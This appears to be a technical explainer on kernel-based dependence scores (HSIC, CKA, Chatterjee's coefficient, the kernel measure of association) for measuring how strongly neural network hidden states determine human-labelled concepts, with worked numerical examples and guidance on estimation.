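# Measuring how far a neural network's representations depend on a concept with kernel dependence scores

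## Representations, concepts and statistical dependence

A kernel dependence score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a neural network's internal activity is related to a property of its inputs that people can name, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the presence of stripes in a photograph. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks learn and why they behave as they do, want such scores because a network's designers choose how it is trained but not what it learns. The scores come from statistics, where a kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two data points.

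### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The representation R of an input is the vector of activations at one chosen layer and, in a language model, at one chosen position in the text. For example, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) recorded these vectors for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) at every layer of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

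A concept C is a property of inputs that people can label. Statistically, C is a random variable whose value is the label of a randomly drawn input. Wang and colleagues worked with twelve concepts. For parts of speech and grammatical relations, they took the labels from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated text. For numerical concepts, such as how probable a word is, they counted occurrences in a corpus. So C can be a category or a number. Either way, someone has to know the correct labels beforehand. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes this requirement for classifiers trained on activations. Any errors in the labels carry over into anything computed from them.

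The usual way to look for C in R is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict the concept from the representation while leaving the network itself alone. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, a linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(W·R + b),

where training sets the weights W and the offset b, and g turns the raw output into a prediction. If such a probe can tell from the activations alone whether a picture contains a cat, information about cats is evidently in there somewhere. A probe with hidden layers of its own can pick up patterns that no weighted sum would reveal.

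### Three claims behind a successful probe

People draw three conclusions from an accurate probe and often conflate them. The first is that one can predict the concept from the representation. The second is that the representation encodes the concept itself, and not only something correlated with it. The third is that the network uses the concept to produce its output.

Accuracy above chance on fresh examples is evidence of predictability, at least for inputs like those in the dataset, but it is much weaker evidence that R carries the concept itself. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency. If a network recorded only how common each word is, a probe could still guess parts of speech better than chance. Word frequency is a confound A here, meaning another property of the inputs that correlates with the concept in the data.

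A layer's representations can depend on a concept without the network using it, since the layer can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) probed a language network for the logical relation between matching parts of two sentences and found it at nearly all the locations tested, even after correcting for what a probe can memorise. Swapping activations between inputs and observing the output showed much larger differences between the locations.

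Experiments sometimes show that a network uses the information a probe recovers. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and probes can recover the state of the board from its activations. Probing alone can't show that the model uses the board state, because the probe might work it out from information the network never uses. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises this concern and answers it with experiments in which researchers altered the activations and the model's predicted moves changed.

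Some philosophers set stricter criteria for representation. Under those in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can also misrepresent the property. A network that sometimes mistakes a dog for a cat may therefore represent cats in the full sense, even though the part of R that represents cats does not match the labels on those inputs. An imperfect match between R and C thus does not prove that the concept is missing.

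A dependence score depends only on the joint distribution of the representation R and the concept C, so on its own it is evidence only about whether C can be predicted from R. Separating the concept from a confound A also requires measurements of A, and showing that the network uses the concept requires intervening on the network.

### Independence and functional determination

Two random variables R and C are independent when learning the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged: P(C ∈ B | R) = P(C ∈ B) for every set B of possible values. At the other extreme, R functionally determines C, meaning that C = f(R) with probability 1 for some function f, which can be arbitrarily complicated. R can determine C without C determining R. For example, a vector of a thousand activations may determine a yes/no label, but the label hardly ever determines the vector.

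Ordinary linear correlation misses both notions, and a parabola shows how. Let X be symmetric around 0 and let Y = X². Anyone who knows X knows Y exactly. Yet the covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = E[X·X²] − E[X]·E[X²] = E[X³] − 0 = 0,

because every positive value of X³ has an equally likely negative twin. (X needs a finite third moment for this.) *On a copula product characterizing independence and perfect functional dependence* (2026) gives the example with a standard normal X, and notes that Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, two correlations based on ranks, come out at zero as well.

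Suppose, in a three-point version, that X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and that Y is 1, 0 and 1 respectively. X could be a representation with a single coordinate, running from hostile through neutral to friendly, and Y the concept "this text is emotional". The best straight line through the three points is flat, at height 2/3. A linear classifier, which can only split the X axis at one point, gets at most two of the three cases right, which is no better than always answering "emotional". A linear probe would therefore fail to detect the concept, even though the representation determines it completely.

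A natural fix is to measure the share of the variance of Y that X explains through any function, linear or not: Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y). *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) shows that this ratio is 1 exactly when Y is a function of X, but that it can be 0 even when X and Y are dependent. This happens if we reverse the parabola and use Y to predict X. If Y = 1, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and if Y = 0, X is 0. The average of X is 0 in both cases, so Y explains none of the variance of X, even though the two are dependent.

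*A new coefficient of correlation* (2019), by the statistician Sourav Chatterjee, introduced a coefficient for numerical Y that equals 0 exactly when the two variables are independent and reaches 1 exactly when X determines Y. For each threshold t, it measures how much of the variance in whether Y is at least t is explained by X. The coefficient is the average of this explained variance over thresholds, divided by the average total variance. In the three-point example it equals 1 for Y given X and 1/4 for X given Y, so it also reflects the direction of dependence. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (2026) explains that these properties at 0 and 1 have since become the standard requirement for a family of directed measures.

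Thresholds only work for values that can be ordered. Kernels don't require an order, so they can also be used for parts of speech and vectors of a thousand activations, which have no natural order.

### Kernels, mean embeddings and MMD

A kernel k(x, x′) takes two data points and returns a number that measures their similarity. The simplest is the linear kernel, which is the dot product ⟨x, x′⟩. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. For unordered labels, a kernel can return 1 if two labels are equal and 0 if not.

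Not every similarity function qualifies. A kernel must be symmetric and positive definite, which means that no weighted sum Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over any set of points comes out negative. Whenever that holds, there is a map φ into some feature space in which the kernel is just a dot product: k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a long review of the subject, illustrates this with the squared dot product on pairs of numbers, for which

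φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂).

For x = (1, 2) and x′ = (3, 1), the dot product is 5, and its square is 25. The dot product of the two feature vectors is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. Squaring the original dot product gives the same answer without building the feature vectors. This matters for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

Averaging feature vectors lets us use a kernel to compare distributions as well as points. The mean embedding of a distribution P is the expected feature vector of a random draw X from P, μ_P = E[φ(X)], and averaging φ over a sample gives an estimate of it. The kernel determines how much information about P the embedding keeps. With the linear kernel, φ(x) = x, so the embedding keeps only the mean of P. The kernel (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)² keeps the mean and the second moments.

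The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between two mean embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, also describe it as the largest gap between the averages under P and under Q of any function in a certain bounded class, and the name comes from there. Its square needs nothing but kernel values:

MMD² = E[k(U, U′)] + E[k(V, V′)] − 2·E[k(U, V)],

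where U and U′ are independent draws from P, and V and V′ from Q. It adds the typical similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the similarity across them.

A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions never share a mean embedding, so that MMD is 0 only when P = Q. The linear kernel is not characteristic. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2010) show in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* that its MMD² is the squared distance between the two means, so it is 0 whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ in other respects.

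The three-point example is such a case. Among emotional texts the representation is −1 or 1 with equal chance; among the rest it is always 0. Both groups have mean 0. Here is the MMD² between them under four kernels:

| Kernel | What the mean embedding keeps | MMD² between the groups | Characteristic on real vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ⟨x, x′⟩ | Mean | 0 | No |
| Quadratic, (1 + ⟨x, x′⟩)² | Mean and second moments | 1 | No |
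| Gaussian, σ = 1 | The whole distribution | 0.355 | Yes |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | The whole distribution | 0.00007 | Yes |

The quadratic kernel separates these groups only because their variances differ. It could not separate a Gaussian distribution from a Laplace distribution (more peaked, with heavier tails) of the same mean and variance, a pair that Gretton and colleagues distinguish with a Gaussian kernel. A higher power would capture more moments, but still only up to a certain order, because polynomial kernels have finite-dimensional feature spaces, as *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (2018) points out.

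A characteristic kernel guarantees that the MMD between two different distributions is not zero, but the MMD can still be very small. In the last row of the table, the bandwidth is ten times too wide, so −1, 0 and 1 count as nearly the same point, and an obvious difference shrinks to less than one part in ten thousand. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of characteristic kernels, clearly different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD if they differ only in fine-scale oscillations. In a finite sample, a difference that small cannot be distinguished from noise.

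For a yes/no concept, a linear kernel can lose information about the representation but not about the label. The mean of a 0/1 label is the frequency of 1s, which fully determines the label's distribution.

We can measure the dependence between R and C by comparing distributions. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of R and C and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. The kernel measure of association η instead compares the distribution of C given R with the overall distribution of C.

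### Why not just report the probe's accuracy?

A score between 0 and 1 is meant to measure how far the representation R determines the concept C, where 0 means that R gives no information about C and 1 means that R determines C completely. A probe's accuracy measures something narrower, which is how well one classifier did on one dataset. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the measured performance depends on the classifier and the dataset as well as on the network, and *DirectProbe* (2021) gives the classifier's influence as a reason to look for methods that don't train one.

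Researchers also disagree about which classifier to use. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest probe, so that success can be attributed to the representation, while others want the most expressive one, because a weak probe underestimates the information. In the three-point example, a linear probe scores 67% and a probe with one hidden layer can score 100% on the same representation.

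Accuracy also has no fixed zero. Constant guessing achieves that 67%, and it would achieve a different accuracy for a rarer concept. Selectivity, which Barez and colleagues define as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on a control task with random labels, partly solves this by providing a baseline. But no fixed value of selectivity means "fully determined", so a selectivity of 0.3 for one concept is hard to compare with 0.4 for another.

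Mutual information, the standard measure of dependence in information theory, needs no probe in principle and is also 0 if and only if the variables are independent. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization*, Li, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) prefer kernel measures because mutual information is harder to estimate and ignores geometry. They imagine a network that places two classes, A and B, along a line, either in two separate spots or interleaved as ABABAB. The mutual information is the same in both cases, but the interleaved arrangement is much harder for any later computation to use.

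Their argument supports HSIC because its kernel on R takes distances into account. It does not support a score that equals 1 whenever R determines C, because that score is also 1 for the interleaved arrangement, where position on the line still determines the class. If a network gives every input a distinct vector and the label depends only on the input, then R determines C at every layer, even in a network with random weights. The population value, which is the score of the true distribution, is therefore 1 at every layer. The estimate from a finite sample can still differ between layers, because it depends on whether inputs with nearby representations tend to share a label.

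## Choosing a measure that is 0 at independence and 1 at functional determination

The best-known kernel measure of dependence in machine learning is HSIC. It is 0 only when the representation R and the concept C are independent, but it has no fixed maximum. The usual normalised version can be close to 0 even when R determines C. The kernel measure of association η, proposed in 2020, is 0 when R and C are independent and 1 when R determines C.

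### HSIC and its normalised form

Let k be a kernel on representations and l a kernel on the concept, and let (R′, C′) and (R″, C″) come from two further random inputs. HSIC, the squared MMD between the joint distribution and the independent one, is then

HSIC(R, C) = E[k(R, R′)·l(C, C′)] + E[k(R, R′)]·E[l(C, C′)] − 2·E[k(R, R′)·l(C, C″)].

The first term is large when inputs with similar representations tend to have similar labels. The other two terms cancel it if R and C are independent. If both kernels are characteristic, this cancellation happens only when R and C are independent.

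For a yes/no concept with frequency p and a linear kernel on the 0/1 label, the formula reduces to

HSIC(R, C) = [p(1 − p)]² · MMD²,

where the MMD is between the representations of inputs with the concept and those without it. In the three-point example from the previous section, where a text is emotional unless R is 0, the squared MMD was 0.355 under a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1. Since p is 2/3, HSIC is 0.0175.

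A nonzero HSIC value is hard to interpret because the largest possible value depends on the kernels. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue against maximising HSIC to preserve information, because HSIC can shrink even when no information is lost. For example, multiplying a representation by a small positive constant can be undone by division, but under a Gaussian kernel of fixed bandwidth, HSIC tends to 0 as the constant shrinks. They do minimise HSIC to remove a concept from language model representations, because this only requires that 0 means independence.

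Normalised HSIC divides by each variable's HSIC with itself:

CKA(R, C) = HSIC(R, C) / √(HSIC(R, R) · HSIC(C, C)).

Researchers call this score centered kernel alignment (CKA) when they use it to compare two representations. It lies between 0 and 1. In the three-point example it is 0.26, even though R determines C.

### When CKA reaches 1

To see what CKA measures, centre the kernel by subtracting each point's average similarity to the others:

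k̃(r, r′) = k(r, r′) − E[k(r, R)] − E[k(R, r′)] + E[k(R, R′)].

Centring l in the same way gives l̃. HSIC is then E[k̃(R, R′)·l̃(C, C′)], and CKA is the cosine of the angle between k̃ and l̃, viewed as two lists with one entry for every pair of inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cosine is 1 exactly when one list is a positive multiple of the other. So a CKA of 1 means that, after centring and up to a constant factor, any two inputs are as similar in representation as they are in label.

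This is a much stricter condition than functional determination. Two inputs with the same label have distance 0 in the feature space of l, so they must also have distance 0 in the feature space of k. If k is characteristic, their representations must then be identical. For a yes/no concept, CKA is therefore 1 only if R takes exactly two values, one per label. No layer of a working language model will meet this condition, because its representations must also distinguish between inputs in many other ways.

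CKA can be below 1 even when the relationship is one-to-one. Suppose the concept in the three-point example has the labels hostile, neutral and friendly, so that R and C determine each other. With a Gaussian kernel on R (σ = 1) and an equality kernel on C, CKA is 0.87, because the Gaussian kernel treats −1 as closer to 0 than to 1, while the equality kernel treats all three labels as equally different.

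The bandwidth alone can move CKA across most of its range. Here is the yes/no version of the example again, where C is whether the text is emotional:

| Bandwidth σ on R | CKA | Does R determine C? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.0025 | Yes |

A very narrow Gaussian kernel is effectively an equality test, since it is almost 0 for any two different points. A very wide one gives nearly the same CKA as a linear kernel, and linear CKA is exactly 0 here because the two groups have the same mean.

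Distance correlation has the same limitation. Statisticians developed its unnormalised form, distance covariance, from the distances between pairs of points rather than from kernels. Roudaki, Gavioli-Akilagun and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Integrated R²*, note that distance covariance and HSIC are now known to be equivalent. The kernel that turns one into the other is

k(x, x′) = ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖),

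and the square of distance correlation is CKA with this kernel on both variables. Distance correlation is 0 only at independence, and it is 1 only if the distances between representations are proportional to the distances between labels. In the yes/no example it is 0.56.

HSIC, CKA and distance correlation are therefore sound tools for detecting dependence, but a low or moderate value gives little indication of whether R determines C.

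### Maximal correlation

In 1959, before kernel dependence scores existed, the mathematician Alfréd Rényi listed properties that a measure of dependence should have. Bücher and Dette (2024) reproduce his list in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*. The measure should be symmetric, it should be 0 if and only if the variables are independent, and it should be 1 if either variable is a function of the other. A measure can satisfy the last condition and still be 1 when neither variable is a function of the other.

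Rényi's own measure, the maximal correlation, can equal 1 even when neither R nor C determines the other. It is the highest ordinary correlation that any function of R can have with any function of C. *Measures of independence and functional dependence* explains that it equals 1 if and only if some non-constant function of R equals some non-constant function of C, so a single shared detail is enough.

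Suppose C is the language of a text, one of 1,000 equally common languages, and R shows only whether the text is in Welsh. The maximal correlation between R and C is 1, because both determine whether the text is in Welsh. But for 999 texts in 1,000, R leaves 999 possible languages. The kernel measure of association is about 0.001 with a kernel that only tests whether two languages are the same.

### The kernel measure of association

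Deb, Ghosal and Sen (2020), in *Measuring Association on Topological Spaces Using Kernels and Geometric Graphs*, compare the distribution of C among inputs with a given representation, P(C|R), with the overall distribution P(C), and average the squared MMD over all representations:

η(C|R) = E[MMD²(P(C|R), P(C))] / E[‖φ(C) − μ‖²].

Here φ is the feature map of the kernel on C, and μ = E[φ(C)] is the mean embedding of the concept. The denominator is the kernel variance of C, the average squared distance between φ(C) and μ. So η is the share of this variance that the representation explains, much like R² in a regression.

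One can also compute η from three average similarities between labels:

η(C|R) = (s_same − s_all) / (s_self − s_all).

The term s_all is the average similarity between the labels of two random inputs, and s_self is the average similarity of a label to itself. For s_same, the average is over pairs of labels drawn independently from P(C|R), the distribution of labels that occur with a randomly chosen representation R. If R and C are independent, two labels that share a representation are on average no more alike than any other two, so s_same equals s_all and η is 0. If R determines C, two labels that share a representation are always identical, so s_same equals s_self and η is 1.

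Like the variance of an ordinary numerical variable, the kernel variance of C is the sum of two parts, the variance between representations and the average variance within them. The score η is the first part divided by the sum. Neither part can be negative, so η stays between 0 and 1.

The two endpoints need different things from the kernel on C:

- **At 0**, the MMD between P(C|R) and P(C) is 0 for almost every representation. A characteristic kernel guarantees that the distributions are then the same, which is what independence means. With a linear kernel on a numerical concept, η becomes the variance ratio Var(E[C|R]) / Var(C), which can be 0 for dependent variables, as in the reversed parabola.
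- **At 1**, two labels with the same representation always have the same feature vector. It is enough that φ is injective, meaning that different labels never share a feature vector. The labels are then equal, P(C|R) has only one possible value, and C is a function of R. The linear kernel passes this test, since its feature map is φ(c) = c.

Deb and colleagues note that injectivity is a much weaker requirement than being characteristic. In practice, a poorly chosen kernel on C is more likely to cause a false 0 than a false 1.

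The definition of η(C|R) contains no kernel on R. It depends on R only through which labels go with which representation, so any invertible transformation of the representation leaves η(C|R) unchanged, whether it is a rotation, a rescaling or an arbitrary nonlinear map. Shrinking the representation, which drives HSIC to 0, therefore has no effect on η(C|R). In the bandwidth example above, η(C|R) is 1 in every row.

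Processing R also cannot raise the score. If R₂ is computed from R₁ alone, then η(C|R₂) ≤ η(C|R₁), because R₂ can only merge groups of inputs that R₁ separates, and merging groups cannot increase the variance between them. In a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's full output, η for a fixed concept therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. It can rise at a single position in a language model, because a later layer can bring in information from other positions.

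### Direction

η is asymmetric, so one has to decide which variable goes first. η(C|R) = 1 means that R determines C. η(R|C) = 1 means that C determines R, so that all inputs with the same label have the same representation and R contains nothing but C.

η(C|R) shows whether a layer contains enough information to recover a concept, while η(R|C) shows how much of the variation in a representation is due to the concept. η(R|C) will usually be tiny for a whole layer, so it is more informative for a small part of the network, such as a single neuron that a researcher suspects is dedicated to one concept.

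A simple example shows how much the two directions can differ, and where CKA falls. Let R be uniform over N states, and let C be a yes/no property that holds in exactly half of them. Both kernels return 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise.

1. R determines C, so η(C|R) = 1 for every N.
2. Two random inputs are in the same state with probability 1/N. If they have the same label, the probability is 2/N, since only half of the states remain. A state's similarity to itself is 1. Hence η(R|C) = (2/N − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N) = 1/(N − 1).
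3. With equality kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared differences between the joint probabilities and those under independence. There are 2N combinations of state and label. Each has probability 1/N or 0, against 1/(2N) under independence, so HSIC(R, C) = 2N · 1/(4N²) = 1/(2N).
4. The same sum gives HSIC(R, R) = (N − 1)/N² and HSIC(C, C) = 1/4. Hence CKA = 1/√(N − 1).

| Number of states N | η of C given R | η of R given C | CKA |
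|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.258 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

With 1,024 states, R carries ten bits of information, one of which is the concept. CKA drops to 0.03 because the other nine bits make inputs with the same label look different. Here CKA is the geometric mean of the scores in the two directions, √(η(C|R)·η(R|C)), as it is whenever both kernels test equality and both variables are uniform. A CKA of 0.03 could therefore come from a representation that determines the concept perfectly but also encodes much else, or from one that is only weakly related to the concept.

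The result also depends on the kernel on R. Suppose the network stores the ten bits as ten coordinates, each −1 or 1, and C is the first of them. A linear kernel on R gives a CKA of 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is about ten times the value under the equality kernel. If C instead indicates whether the first two coordinates agree, the linear kernel gives 0, while the equality kernel still gives about 0.03. η(C|R) is 1 in all cases.

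η(R|C) also needs a kernel on R, so it loses the invariance that η(C|R) has. For Gaussian and distance kernels, Deb and colleagues show that it survives rotations and shifts of the variable that carries the kernel, but arbitrary invertible maps can change it.

One can make η symmetric by taking the larger of its values in the two directions, which is 1 if and only if at least one variable is a function of the other. For hidden states, this discards useful information, because the maximum is 1 in every row of the table and we can't tell from it whether R contains one bit or ten. Deb, Ghosal and Sen (2024), in *Distribution-free Measures of Association based on Optimal Transport*, defend the asymmetry as intentional, since predicting Y from X can be much easier than predicting X from Y.

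Neither direction alone separates a concept from a confound. A layer that gives every input its own vector determines both completely. If η(R|C) were 1, R could vary only with C, which would rule out a separate contribution from a confound, but real layers score far below 1. Kernel partial correlation, a relative of η that takes a measured confound into account, is meant for cases between these two extremes.

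### Chatterjee's coefficient and numerical concepts

Chatterjee's coefficient ξ, which averages over thresholds, is the special case of η that uses the distance kernel on the numerical concept's ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Deb and colleagues proved this in 2024. The ranks are necessary, although Roudaki and colleagues state the identity without them. For example, for two normally distributed variables with correlation 0.5, η with the distance kernel on the raw values is 0.134, while ξ is 0.145.

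Using ranks is an advantage for concepts such as the probability of a word, because ξ is the same for probabilities and log probabilities, which have the same order. Taking logarithms does change η with a Gaussian or distance kernel on the values themselves, because it alters which probabilities count as close.

Between the endpoints, the kernel on a numerical concept affects the value. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, Deb and colleagues calculate that the distance kernel gives

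η = 1 − √(1 − ρ²),

and the linear kernel gives ρ². At ρ = 0.9 these are 0.56 and 0.81. Both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the correlation strengthens, but one shouldn't compare a score from one kernel with a score from another.

A value between 0 and 1 also doesn't determine the form of the relationship. *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2026) gives three quite different dependence structures that all have ξ = 0.25. A quarter of the variance might be explained evenly across all inputs, or almost completely for some inputs and not at all for the rest.

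Some variants of ξ may not identify both endpoints. *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties* (2024) generalises the coefficient and proves that the new versions identify functional dependence. For independence, it proves only that independent variables score 0, which leaves open whether a dependent pair could also score 0.

### Kernel integrated R²

η divides the total explained variance by the total variance. If a concept varies a great deal in one respect and very little in another, the first dominates the score. Roudaki and colleagues propose a measure that normalises locally instead. (The "R²" in its name is the coefficient of determination from regression and has nothing to do with the representation R.)

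They pick a reference label c and record how similar each input's label is to it, which gives an ordinary number, l(C, c). They then calculate what share of this number's variance R explains, and average the shares over reference labels drawn from the distribution of C:

D(C|R) = 1 − E_c[ E[Var(l(C, c) | R)] / Var(l(C, c)) ].

Given a continuous characteristic kernel and some mild conditions, D is 0 if and only if R and C are independent, and 1 if and only if C is a function of R. D has the same endpoints as η but differs from it between them.

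The motivation is that an average over all thresholds can hide a strong relationship in the tails of a numerical variable. Few inputs exceed a very high threshold, so whether an input exceeds it has little variance. In a simulation with 100 observations, Roudaki and colleagues let X affect the spread of Y but not its mean. Independence tests based on D detected the dependence more often than tests based on η or ξ. The same happened when Y was a rotation in three-dimensional space. These experiments measure only how well D detects dependence, so they don't show whether its middle values are more informative.

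For unordered labels, local normalisation can give an unexpectedly high score when R can't tell rare labels apart. Suppose that 90% of texts are neutral, 5% hostile and 5% friendly, and that R separates neutral texts from the rest but can't distinguish hostile from friendly. With an equality kernel, R explains all of the variance in whether a text is neutral, 47% of the variance in whether it is hostile, and the same share for friendly. D weights these shares by each label's frequency p, which gives 0.95, while η weights them by p(1 − p), which gives 0.73. Here η is more informative for anyone who cares about the rare labels.

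### Yes/no concepts and the Brier score

Most of these choices disappear when the concept has only two values. Let p be the frequency of the concept and π(R) = P(C = 1|R) the probability that an input with representation R has it. Any kernel on C maps the two values to two points in its feature space, φ(0) and φ(1), separated by a distance d.

The mean embedding of P(C|R) lies on the line between the two points, a fraction π(R) of the way along. The mean embedding of P(C) lies a fraction p of the way along. So the squared MMD between them is (π(R) − p)²·d², and the kernel variance of C is p(1 − p)·d². The factor d² cancels, leaving

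η(C|R) = Var(π(R)) / (p(1 − p)).

Every kernel that distinguishes the two labels, and so every characteristic kernel, gives the same value.

Forecasters know this quantity from a different context. The Brier score of a probabilistic prediction is its mean squared distance from the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. The Brier skill score is the share by which a forecaster improves on always predicting the base rate p. The best possible probe would output π(R) itself. Its Brier score is E[π(R)(1 − π(R))], the base rate's is p(1 − p), and the improvement is

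1 − E[π(R)(1 − π(R))] / (p(1 − p)) = Var(π(R)) / (p(1 − p)).

For a yes/no concept, η(C|R) is the Brier skill score of the best possible probe. No probe can have a higher expected skill on new inputs, so a trained probe's skill on held-out data estimates a lower bound on η.

This makes the score easier to relate to accuracy. Suppose a concept is present in half of all inputs, and the best probe is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Then π(R) is 0.9 or 0.1, and its variance is 0.16. Dividing by the concept's variance, 0.25, gives η = 0.64. If confidence and accuracy were both 99%, η would be about 0.96.

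When a concept is rare, accuracy can miss its relationship with R. Suppose 1% of inputs have the concept, and R places all of them within a tenth of the data, where each input has a 10% chance of having it. The most accurate classifier using R still predicts "no" for every input and scores 99%, the same as without R. But η is 0.09, because R changes the probability that an input has the concept.

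For yes/no concepts, several of the competing measures are also equal. ξ has only one threshold that matters, and D has the same explained share for both reference labels, so both equal η(C|R). Every function of a two-valued concept is a rescaled and shifted copy of the label, so the squared maximal correlation equals η(C|R) too, and the Welsh problem can't arise. CKA still differs because it depends on the kernel on R.

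With three or more unordered labels, the choice of kernel on C matters again. A reasonable default is an equality kernel, which makes η the skill score for the version of the Brier score that sums squared errors over all labels. A kernel that treats some labels as partly similar, such as two kinds of noun, penalises confusion between them less.

### The price of an exact 1

Any score that identifies both independence and functional determination has an unavoidable weakness, which is that it can stay at 1 while the joint distribution approaches independence. In the interleaved arrangement ABABAB from the previous section, two classes alternate in stripes along a line. If R is uniform on the line and the stripes become narrower, R still determines the class, so η(C|R) stays at 1. But the joint distribution approaches independence, because any stretch of the line much wider than a stripe contains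 about equal amounts of A and B. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel falls towards 0.

Bücher and Dette show that the problem affects every measure that is 0 at independence and 1 at functional determination. No such measure is continuous with respect to weak convergence, the standard notion of one distribution approaching another. They prove a stronger result for ξ. For any two independent variables with continuous distributions and any value between 0 and 1, there are pairs of variables whose joint distributions come arbitrarily close to that of the independent pair while ξ stays at the chosen value.

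A finite sample can't distinguish distributions that are close enough together, so the consequences are practical:

- For any reasonably well-behaved test of independence and any sample size, there are cases with ξ = 1 that the test detects hardly more often than its false-positive rate.
- A 95% confidence interval for ξ whose endpoints depend continuously on the data, and which is valid for all continuous distributions, must be enormous. With probability at least 90%, it contains everything from the true value up to 1.

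Even when the estimate is low, the true value could be 1, because R might determine C in some extremely intricate way. Bücher and Dette add that confidence intervals that become accurate for each fixed distribution as the sample grows may still exist and be useful.

Less contrived relationships cause less trouble. If C is a smooth function of R plus a little noise, for example, η typically falls gradually as the noise increases. Deb and colleagues prove that η is continuous under a stronger kind of convergence, which also covers pairs of labels drawn for the same representation. The stripes don't converge to independence in this stronger sense, because two labels drawn at the same point always agree, however narrow the stripes become, whereas under independence they would disagree half the time.

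CKA does not have this weakness, but it would need to have it to be 0 at independence and 1 at functional determination. CKA's advantage is that it gives higher scores to simple geometric arrangements, which is a reason to prefer it when those matter. η(C|R) is the better choice for measuring whether a representation determines a concept, with an equality kernel for labels and a Gaussian or rank-based distance kernel for numbers. Its mathematical properties are well established, but it appears to be untried on the hidden states of neural networks, where published studies have used HSIC and CKA.

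The table assumes characteristic kernels wherever a measure uses them, and that neither variable is constant.

| Measure | 0 exactly when | 1 exactly when | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | R and C are independent | No fixed meaning; the upper end depends on the kernels | Yes |
| Normalised HSIC (CKA) | R and C are independent | The centred similarities of R and C are proportional | Yes |
| Distance correlation | R and C are independent | The distances within R and C are proportional | Yes |
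| Maximal correlation | R and C are independent | Some non-constant function of R equals some function of C | Yes |
| Chatterjee's ξ, for numerical C | R and C are independent | C is a function of R | No |
| Kernel measure of association, η of C given R | R and C are independent | C is a function of R | No |
| Kernel integrated R², D of C given R | R and C are independent | C is a function of R | No |

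## Computing the score from hidden states

Estimating η(C|R) requires a sample of inputs, each with a hidden state and a label. The definition compares the labels of inputs that share a representation, but almost no two inputs in a real layer do. Statisticians handle this either by treating inputs with nearby representations as if they shared one, or by fitting a smooth function from representations to labels. Both methods depend on choices made before the calculation.

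### Preparing the hidden states and labels

The score describes one distribution of inputs, so it changes with how common the concept is. Suppose a layer carries a single yes/no signal that is correct for 90% of inputs with the concept and 90% of those without it. If half of the inputs have the concept, η is 0.64. If only 1% have it, η is 0.07, because most of the positive signals are then false alarms. The concept should therefore be as common in the sample as in the inputs the conclusions are about. Duplicates should also be removed, since two copies of a text have the same hidden state and the same label, which looks like strong dependence.

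The next step is to choose a layer and position. For a property of a word, the activations at that word are the natural choice. If the model splits the word into several tokens and processes text from left to right, only the activations at the word's last token depend on the whole word. For a property of a whole text, such as its sentiment, we can use the activations at the last token or average them over all tokens. Averaging discards information, so the score's population value can't be higher for the average than for all positions together.

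Rescaling the activations leaves the population value of η(C|R) unchanged, but it affects the estimate because it changes which inputs are close together. If a layer has 999 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and one with a standard deviation of 100, that one coordinate accounts for 91% of the average squared distance between inputs. The usual remedy is to standardise every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, as Roudaki and colleagues do with their real data, but coordinates that contain only noise then count as much as the others. Another option is cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. Reducing the activations to a few principal components makes close neighbours easier to find, but it can lower the population value.

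The kernel on C depends on the type of concept:

| Concept | Kernel on C | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Any kernel that separates the two labels | All give the same score |
| Unordered classes | 1 for equal labels, 0 otherwise | Treats all confusions as equally bad |
| Graded | Distance kernel on ranks, or Gaussian | Only ranks are unaffected by taking logarithms |
| Text, such as a free-form description | Gaussian kernel on sentence embeddings | Different texts need different embeddings |

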